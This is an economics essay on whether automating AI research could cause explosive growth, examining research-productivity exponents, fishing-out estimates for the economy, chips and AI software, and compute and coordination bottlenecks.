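Chip research may remain mostly human for years after AI automates software research. Cunningham and colleagues do not model software, hardware and data as separate sectors, and leave that to future work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general model with such sectors. Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of its four authors, also supplied the mathematics behind Forethought's note.

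They describe research as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Two feedback loops strengthen each other. In the technological loop, better software might help engineers design chips, and those chips then run more software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops outweighs diminishing returns to ideas.

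Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and automation in the other sectors reaches only 5 per cent, the simulation produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years.

A small extension of the two-field model shows how 5 per cent could make such a difference. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in machine effort raises total effort by 1 per cent in a fully automated field and by 0.05 per cent in one that is 5 per cent automated. Each field then contributes its returns multiplied by its degree of automation. For the economic loop, suppose machines do 5 per cent of the work in producing output and a constant share of output pays for new machines. The returns in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper's calibration.

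| Activity | Returns if fully automated | Degree of automation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Building machines | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.10 |

Software research alone would not make growth explode here. Automating a small share of chip research brings the total above one because the returns to chip research are so high. If those returns were 2 instead of 5, the total would be 0.95 and there would be no explosion. Lowering the returns to software research from 0.8 to 0.65 would have the same effect. Doubling the automation of production would add only 0.05. Whether growth explodes therefore depends most on the returns to software research, and next on the returns to chip research multiplied by the share of that research that machines do.

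The date is even more sensitive. In the one-field model with constant compute, the number of years to infinity is

r / (λ·(r − 1)·g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate of software at the start. If software begins by growing at 100 per cent a year and λ is 1, the formula gives six years for an r of 1.2. It gives 11 years for 1.1 and 21 years for 1.05. Halving either λ or the initial growth rate doubles the time. Forethought cites a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the software loop, which covers everything from no explosion at all to one in about 17 months. A six-year figure is therefore best understood as the outcome of one set of assumptions.

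### Bottlenecks in the human part of research

The table assumes that machines can always make up for the work people still do. If the tasks complement each other, automating a fixed 5 per cent of them soon stops helping. Suppose chip research consists of equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Even infinitely fast machines at 5 per cent of the tasks would raise chip research only once, by about 5 per cent. The table's lasting contribution of 0.25 would then fall towards zero, and the total would drop from 1.10 to about 0.85, too low for an explosion.

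Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In the same example, very fast machines can at most double research effort when they do half the tasks, quadruple it when they do three-quarters, and raise it tenfold when they do 90 per cent. Each further doubling requires halving the share of tasks that people still do. To keep chip research effort growing at 25 per cent a year by this route, that share has to shrink at 25 per cent a year.

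Evidence about fishing-out is not enough to determine whether automation will happen that quickly. Chip research could have high returns and still progress slowly because people have to run the experiments or check the designs. As Chan and colleagues note, slow growth in compute could then slow software progress too.

### The time between generations of chips

High returns also do not guarantee fast progress, because someone has to manufacture each new chip before it can help design the next. Ord recounts a simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that leaves out manufacturing time. In it, AIs take over the work behind Moore's Law. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

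Solomonoff's model assumes that difficulty doesn't rise, but adding a moderate rise changes the result little. If β is 0.2, Jones's rough figure for chips, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years. If β is 1, every doubling takes two years. If β is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Manufacturing could matter far more. If each doubling requires a new factory that takes two years to build, ten doublings take at least 20 years, even if AI does the research quickly and ideas are easy to find. Ord points out that feedback loops in AI research range from seconds, for improving the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the finest patterns on today's chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system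 stays the same.

Six years would allow about three generations of factories at the construction speeds *GATE* uses. An explosion that soon would have to come mainly from better software or from chip designs that existing factories can make.

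## How strong is fishing-out in the whole economy and in chip research?

Jones's rough figures for β imply strong fishing-out in the American economy and none in computer chips. They come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The result for chips holds under most alternative assumptions, but the result for the economy depends on how economists measure ideas and on how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

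### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2 per cent a year, and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

They count researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment.

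For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures new ideas by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity, meaning TFP growth per effective researcher, has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year.

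This figure could be misleading if researchers had spread their work over more and more products, as in the rival growth models described earlier, so Bloom and colleagues also studied single products. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, the pace of Moore's Law, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In farming, they compared research effort with the growth of yields per acre. In medicine, they looked at new drugs and years of life saved from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell by about 3.5 per cent a year for new drugs and, with medical publications as the measure of effort, by about 3.7 per cent a year for heart disease. Their data on individual firms show declines of 8 to 10 per cent a year.

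Bloom and colleagues chose cases in which they could match research to its results, which ruled out some obvious candidates. For example, they left out the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they did not know how to add up the relevant research (quoted in Erdil and colleagues).

### From research productivity to β

If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of ideas. This gives 3.1 for the economy (5.1/1.65) and about 0.2 for chips (6.8/35).

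| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, wider research | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, wider research | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is far lower for chips because they improved about 20 times as fast. Each doubling of the number of transistors reduced research productivity by 13 per cent, whereas each doubling of TFP would reduce it by 88 per cent.

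Chips show how ideas can get harder to find without fishing-out. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, growing roughly three-million-fold. Each doubling at the end took 18 times as much research as one at the beginning, but it also added millions of times as many transistors. The average researcher therefore added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971, whereas fishing-out would have required that number to fall.

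The estimates for crops depend on which research counts. The narrow measure covers only work on better seeds, while the wider one also includes work on protecting and maintaining crops, such as developing pesticides. For cotton, switching to the wider measure changes the estimate from severe fishing-out to rising research productivity. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that when a field is new, a narrow measure of effort starts from a low base and can grow much faster than a broad one, which makes β look higher. Medicine has no β in the table because counts of new drugs and of years of life saved measure yearly results, and the formula requires a stock of ideas.

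### How the choice of unit changes β

β also depends on the unit for ideas, as in the earlier example of counting transistors by length or by area. The number of transistors per chip grew by about 35 per cent a year, but TFP in the semiconductor industry grew by only about 14 per cent. With TFP as the measure, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 0.4 for the industry instead of 0.2. In general, if one measure of ideas is another raised to the power m, its β is the other's divided by m.

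Chip research shows no fishing-out in either unit, but in the whole economy the result can depend on the unit. Growiec's A is software quality, while the β of 3.1 is for TFP. If a 1 per cent improvement in software quality raises TFP by 0.5 per cent, and all TFP growth comes from software, then software quality has grown twice as fast as TFP. For software quality, β is then 1.55 and φ is −0.55. This is fishing-out in Jones's sense but not in Growiec's, because φₛ, which is 1 + φ, is 0.45.

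The second assumption is doubtful because better machines, which Growiec counts as hardware, have also raised TFP. If software produced only half of TFP growth, software quality grew at the same rate as TFP and β goes back to 3.1. Using the published β directly in Growiec's formula therefore assumes that these two corrections cancel.

Other corrections raise β. Erdil and colleagues point out that Jones has distinguished gains due to new ideas from gains due to better use of people and resources. If better use accounted for a quarter of past TFP growth, ideas grew more slowly than TFP, and the economy's β rises from 3.1 to about 4.1.

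Bloom and colleagues say that ideas are getting harder to find because a constant number of researchers no longer produces a constant percentage gain. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, asking why that should be the benchmark. This is a fair question about the word "harder", and a different benchmark would change how we describe the historical record, but the formulas for AI-driven growth would still need the same exponent.

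### Why the data cannot separate λ from β

The β estimate of 3.1 assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If they do, part of the fall in output per researcher comes from crowding, and the remaining problems need not have become as hard as 3.1 implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites both of Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β for the economy, 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75.

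Over the period they studied, the effective number of researchers grew by about 4.3 per cent a year and TFP by about 1.65 per cent, while the TFP growth rate fell by about 0.8 per cent a year. Many pairs of exponents fit these three numbers equally well. The first two rows of the table use the published estimates, and the other rows are derived from the same growth rates.

| λ | β | φ | r | Immediate effect of doubling the number of researchers |
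|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 0.32 | Growth of ideas rises by 100% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.31 | Growth of ideas rises by 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.28 | Growth of ideas rises by 41% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.22 | Growth of ideas rises by 19% |

The rows differ most in the last column. To tell the rows apart, an economist would need data in which research effort jumped while the idea stock stayed about the same. But research effort has mostly risen smoothly alongside TFP, so economists can estimate r from this history much better than they can estimate λ or β separately.

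If λ is below about 0.2, the US data no longer imply fishing-out in Jones's sense. But r, which determines how far ideas lag behind hardware, changes much less with λ than β does. In every row of the table, ideas grow less than half as fast as hardware, even after allowing for better ideas to enlarge the machine workforce, so the lag is a firmer result than the fishing-out. For chips, a lower λ only reduces a β that is already small.

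Even the assumption that research effort matters can be hard to confirm. Erdil and colleagues suggest that a measure of effort should at least explain progress better than setting λ to zero does. They report that the available measures often fail this test. Research may still contribute to progress when a measure fails, since the measure may leave out people or equipment that were important, or the effort and progress series may both be too smooth to show a connection.

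### Pooled estimates of knowledge spillovers

Many economists have estimated φ by comparing countries, industries or periods, often using patents to measure new ideas. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled these estimates in a meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as one observation. According to Erdil and colleagues, the meta-regression showed weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. In Jones's equation, that corresponds to a φ somewhat below one, close to the figure for chips and far from −2.1.

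Such estimates may be too high. Suppose the number of new patents in a country grows by 5 per cent a year, and an economist measures the country's stock of ideas by adding up past patents. This stock eventually settles at about 20 times the yearly number, so it also grows by 5 per cent a year. A simple regression would then show that a 1 per cent larger stock goes with 1 per cent more new patents, even if old patents had no effect on new ones.

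Selective publication may add to the problem. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?* is a meta-analysis of a related effect, how much one firm's research raises the productivity of others. It found a positive average effect, but a smaller one than most narrative reviews report. When the analysis focused on studies with enough statistical power, the effect was too small to matter in practice. Economists who estimate φ are measuring something different, but they face similar temptations to publish large positive results.

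The same two economists, Sequeira and Neves, also pooled estimates of λ in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2018). They found that the average estimate is lower in studies that include only rich countries or measure research resources by population. If λ really is lower in rich countries, the β for the American economy is probably well below 3.1.

### Research equipment

If a laboratory hires more researchers without buying more equipment, each researcher may make fewer discoveries even though ideas are no harder to find. For example, if researchers and equipment are equally important at first and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.75, doubling only the researchers raises the number of discoveries by 39 per cent, so discoveries per researcher fall by 31 per cent. An economist who counted only researchers could mistake this decline for fishing-out.

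In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) conclude that the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce in the United States, and that ideas have not become harder to find. They estimated the country's stock of research equipment and related it, together with research labour, to patent applications between 1968 and 2019. They put the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour at 0.7 to 0.8. They also found that the productivity of research labour trended upward by about 1 per cent a year, while the productivity of equipment rose and fell without a clear trend.

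Bloom and colleagues partly account for equipment, because their measure starts from total R&D spending. The research blog Nintil notes that they also discuss a "lab equipment" version of their calculation. But dividing spending by a wage counts a dollar spent on instruments the same as a dollar spent on researchers. If the two are complements, the balance between them matters, and total spending does not show it.

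The use of patents is the weaker part of the case. Patents per researcher can rise while growth per researcher falls if each new patent improves productivity by less than earlier ones did, or if changes in patent law make patents easier to obtain. The study gives good reason to doubt that harder problems explain the whole fall in research productivity, but it does not provide a new β for TFP.

### Slower growth without harder ideas

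The slowdown in TFP may also have causes outside research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years and splits the path from research to growth into two steps.

They found no general decline in the first step, from research to patents. Patents per unit of R&D input rose on average, and a 1 per cent increase in R&D brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. In the second step, from patents to growth, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. However, the growth not explained by patents declined.

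One objection is that firms may be patenting more trivial inventions. The abstract of an earlier version, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2025), reports little evidence that all firms share a long-run decline in high-quality patenting, which partly answers the objection.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that, if this account is right, AI may do less for growth than the number of new researchers suggests. A huge workforce of AI researchers is the right remedy if falling research productivity is the main constraint, but it will help less if firms already find enough ideas and something else limits growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that the difficulty may be in selling new ideas.

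But most of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and only a small part comes from the slowdown in TFP growth. Even if ideas had nothing to do with the slowdown, β would fall only from 3.1 to about 2.6. The panel also covers about half of the period since 1930, so it cannot account for the earlier decades.

The finding about patents is also compatible with ideas getting harder to find in the weaker sense. Fort and colleagues link productivity growth to growth in patents. If a firm obtains 100 patents every year, its yearly number does not grow, and its total grows by a smaller percentage each year. Steady productivity growth therefore requires more and more patents each year, and it also requires more and more research unless patents per researcher rise just as quickly.

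### What the estimates imply for ideas and hardware

The last table shows the results of putting the estimates for the economy and for chips into the three versions of the long-run formula from the earlier sections. Each ratio is the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of hardware. For chips, the ideas themselves improve hardware, so the denominator is instead the growth rate of the number of machines.

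| Estimate | β | λ | Research effort depends on hardware alone: λ/β | Better ideas enlarge the machine workforce: λ/(β − λ) | Growiec's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, no duplication | 3.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Economy, some duplication | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.45 | Assumes λ = 1 |
| Economy, β converted to software quality | 1.55 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Chips, measured by transistors | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Explosive | Counts chips as hardware |
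| Chips, measured by TFP | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | Explosive | Counts chips as hardware |

The third row uses the earlier example in which a 1 per cent improvement in software raises TFP by 0.5 per cent and better software accounts for all TFP growth. No one has measured these figures, which are assumed here to test how much the unit matters. Under these assumptions, software can keep pace with hardware or even outgrow it, although the first row is based on the same history. A firmer answer for the economy would require knowing how much of past TFP growth came from better software in Growiec's sense, which includes human know-how as well as computer programs.

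The first column for chips mostly reflects past growth rates. Research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and the number of transistors by 35 per cent, about five times as fast. Davidson's figure of 5.2, from which *GATE* starts, is almost the same. A β based on past decades does not show how close chips are to their physical limits.

Even with the economy's r of about 0.32, explosive growth remains possible if ideas improve hardware as well as software. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calculates that fixed resources such as land could account for almost a third of production without preventing explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek's condition gives the same limit.

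## How strong is fishing-out in AI software?

For AI software, most central estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, compared with roughly 0.3 for the American economy. These estimates imply little or no fishing-out. If they are right, software will improve faster than the computers that run it once machines do the research, because that requires only that r be above one half. But laboratories have been adding computing power as well as researchers, and an estimate that attributes all the resulting progress to researchers will be too high.

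### How economists estimate r for software

Estimating the strength of fishing-out requires a measure of software progress, a measure of research effort and a model that links them. The usual measure of progress is efficiency, meaning how much less computation a new program needs to match an old one. If this year's language models reach a given test score with a third of the computation that last year's needed, efficiency has tripled.

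Later work builds on the methods that Erdil and colleagues set out in 2024. The simplest method estimates r from the earlier result that, in steady growth, ideas grow at r times the rate of research effort. If software quality grows by 60 per cent a year and research effort by 50 per cent, r is 1.2.

Erdil and colleagues also developed methods that treat progress as partly random, and applied them to the chess program Stockfish. Its developers update it often, and anyone can measure how much computation each version needs to play as well as an earlier one. Between 2013 and 2024 its efficiency rose unevenly, with a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. A model of smooth progress can't account for that jump, so Erdil and colleagues looked for models that can. They estimate r for chess at 0.83. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,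 uses their standard error to calculate a range of 0.53 to 1.12.

AI research has no record as detailed as Stockfish's. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) had only an average rate of progress for each of three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error). They measured effort by counting research papers, then used Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible exponents and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

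In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

Tadepalli's estimate is the newest and comes closer to measuring what an automated laboratory would need. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run a model, whereas earlier estimates for AI use the computation needed to train one. Tadepalli averages four measures of progress, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models, and gets growth of 92 per cent a year. The staff of leading laboratories has grown by about 86 per cent a year, or 2.4-fold, since late 2022. Dividing the first rate by the second gives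 an r of 1.07.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range | β at the central r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | — |
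| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

The ranges for Ho and Whitfill cover 90 per cent of the probability, and those for chess and Tadepalli cover 95 per cent. If λ is 1, only the central estimate for chess implies fishing-out in Jones's sense, and the effect is mild. Fishing-out in Growiec's sense would require an r below one half, and only the ranges for reinforcement learning and Tadepalli extend that low.

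The separate estimates of λ and β are much less reliable than their ratio, r. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which is almost exactly at the threshold of 1 above which there is fishing-out in Jones's sense. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, although the pace should less than double because some work is duplicated. Ho and Whitfill accept that such a value is unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. If λ is really 1 and the ratio is right, β is about 0.7 and there is no fishing-out.

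Paper counts are also a rough guide to effort. Language models use "residual connections", which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly. If so, a broader measure would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. Tadepalli cites growth of about 23 per cent a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, and dividing by that rate instead would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

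Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of software progress leave out both improvements made after a model's main training and better software for connecting models to tools. Including these would raise r.

### What r implies for the speed of progress

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. With constant compute, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), and the averages give λ − β = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the previous one.

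For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how quickly training has become more efficient. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace. The same series reaches infinitely many doublings after 19 months, so the model is close to breaking down where the calculation stops.

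If r is instead 0.4 and λ is 1, then β is 2.5, φ is −1.5 and φₛ is −0.5, so there is fishing-out in both senses. The exponent λ − β is −1.5, so each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 13 |
| Third | 2.6 | 36 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 102 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 288 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times as good in the first case and four times as good in the second, where progress has slowed to an eighth of its initial pace.

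Both columns start at today's pace, but full automation would immediately enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

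Fishing-out would quickly erase such a gain. Suppose the larger workforce made progress ten times as fast on the first day. With an r of 0.4 and constant compute, the pace would fall back to today's after about two months, when software would be 4.6 times as good. After that, software would improve more slowly than it does now.

### Research also needs computing power for experiments

AI researchers, however numerous, would still need computers to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate, mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending. They estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 130 per cent a year after late 2022, while its staff grew by 85 per cent a year. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew by about 115 per cent a year. Software grew by about 110 per cent a year,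 so r, the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort, is 0.96.

The need for compute matters more after automation, because the number of AI researchers can then rise much faster than the number of experiments. In one case Ho and Whitfill consider, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is one, so doubling the researchers without adding compute for experiments raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This makes κ, the percentage by which effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent, one-third instead of one. An explosion with constant compute requires κ·r to exceed one, but their highest estimate of this product, for language models, is 0.63.

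This would prevent an explosion from software alone, but software would not necessarily lag behind hardware. If compute keeps growing, software in the long run grows r/(1 − κ·r) times as fast as compute. A κ of zero means extra AI researchers add nothing without extra compute. The table applies this formula to several values of r.

| r | κ = 1 | κ = 1/3 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
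| 0.83 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| 1.26 | Explosive | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.89 | Explosive | 5.1 | 1.9 |

Software grows more slowly than compute whenever r is below 1/(1 + κ). This threshold is one half if better software enlarges the research workforce in full (κ = 1), but it rises to three-quarters if κ is one-third and to one if κ is zero. A shortage of experiments lowers κ, which makes moderate fishing-out more harmful. With the chess estimate of r = 0.83, software could grow anywhere from somewhat more slowly than compute to almost five times as fast, depending on how heavily research relies on experiments.

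Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that need. They collected data on compute and research labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers could easily make up for missing compute. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, so this is effectively zero, which means researchers could not make up for missing experiments.

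The two results lead to opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above one, software alone can produce an explosion when λ exceeds β, the usual condition that r is above one. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ above one, meaning that research gets easier as it advances. Even a constant staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

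The choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If every useful test has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, even adding hardware may not help much. A laboratory that triples both the size of its training runs and its research compute can run no more of these tests than before.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate, which gives some support to this pessimistic view. But a reader pointed out in reply that researchers first found three of the largest advances in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern AI chip. One of these advances is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such experiments use about one ten-millionth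 of the computation of the largest current training runs. An improvement can be worth more at large scale and still be visible at small scale, so the key question is how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small-scale ones.

Eth and Davidson also reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps less if experiments have to match the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms improve those runs in the same proportion, so the required size of an experiment grows enough to offset the savings.

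Software progress could speed up greatly for a while even if a shortage of compute held it back. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, the same value that Growiec and colleagues use for production. At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Using the chess estimate of r and setting λ to 1, software could improve 17-fold before fishing-out brought the pace back to today's. If software now doubles every 4.5 months, that improvement would take about five months, compared with 18 at today's pace.

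### Limits on working in parallel

Adding researchers may stop helping long before the shortage of compute becomes severe, which is another reason to doubt a high r. In the standard equation, a large enough workforce can achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

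Trammell proposes that research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls this technology "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example. He thinks that in human research it has usually improved fast enough for the number of researchers to be the tighter limit. Automation could reverse that by increasing the number of researchers faster than the technology improves.

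If coordination improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions from r still hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

An r below one rules out an explosion in Trammell's model, as it does in the standard model, but an r above one no longer guarantees an explosion. The long-run ratio of software growth to hardware growth also becomes harder to predict. When coordination limits research, buying more computers adds few discoveries, although faster chips would still shorten each experiment. Software could then lag behind hardware even if ideas were not getting much harder to find.

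Machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but coordination problems could eventually cancel it out as the number of copies rises. Copies of the same model also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones.

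Nobody has measured how fast coordination improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Ideas would have little time to get harder to find because the period is short. The experiment could therefore separate a low λ from a high β, which is not possible with historical data.

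### Improvements that depend on scale

Some measured software progress may come from larger computers. The Transformer improves large models much more than small ones, so if a laboratory adopts it and then trains ever larger models, the measured gain keeps rising without any further discovery. Chan and colleagues warn that this makes r look too high, and that r would be lower if compute stopped growing or grew slowly.

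Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that shows how large the problem could be. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and used the results to estimate the gains at the scale of the largest models. The innovations they examined made training about 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold, or about 9 per cent a year.

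If only that 9 per cent counted as software progress, and effort grew by 86 per cent a year, r would be about 0.1. Software would then grow about 12 per cent as fast as compute in the long run, which would indicate severe fishing-out. This is an extreme reading, because the two rates come from different periods and because inventing the Transformer also took research. But the study does show that a company with constant compute could not expect software to keep improving at its recent pace, even with unlimited researchers.

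When hardware keeps expanding, scale-dependent improvements keep producing gains, so their dependence on scale matters less for overall growth in AI capabilities. It mainly changes how much of that growth economists should attribute to research rather than hardware.

### How fast software and AI hardware are growing now

Recent growth rates vary so widely that software could be improving faster or slower than hardware. The table gives each rate as a yearly multiple and as a continuously compounded percentage. The software figures come from Tadepalli's survey, except for the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use.

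| Measure | Yearly multiple | Growth rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | |
| Training efficiency, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 99% | 58–185% |
| Training efficiency, recent estimate | 6.3 | 185% | — |
| Efficiency of running models, from prices | 3.2 | 117% | 43–191% |
| Training efficiency, image recognition | 2.5 | 92% | 33–208% |
| Training efficiency, gains independent of scale | 1.1 | 9% | — |
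| **Hardware** | | | |
| Computing performance per dollar | 1.3 | 26% | — |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 119% | — |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5 | 150% | — |

The figure for world capacity comes from Epoch AI's finding, cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), that it doubles every seven months. The figures for performance per dollar and the size of training runs are again from Tadepalli. Leading companies are expanding at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, where it rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

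Prices can make software progress look even faster. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But that drop also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. The 3.2-fold figure in the table excludes the effect of hardware, but it is based on a few openly available models over a short period.

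World computing capacity is the closest match to Growiec's K, which includes both better chips and more of them. Software growth of 92 to 117 per cent a year is about 77 to 98 per cent of capacity's growth rate. On the slowest measure, software grows less than a tenth as fast as capacity, and on the fastest, about one and a half times as fast. Software appears to grow much faster than performance per dollar alone on most measures.

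None of these ratios is the long-run ratio under full automation. The current rapid improvement in software reflects fast hiring as much as the difficulty of research. Laboratories have expanded their staff by 86 per cent a year, a pace that would make that staff more than 5,000 times as large within a decade. If staff growth slowed to 10 per cent a year and compute made no separate contribution, Tadepalli's r of 1.07 would eventually give software growth of only about 11 per cent a year.

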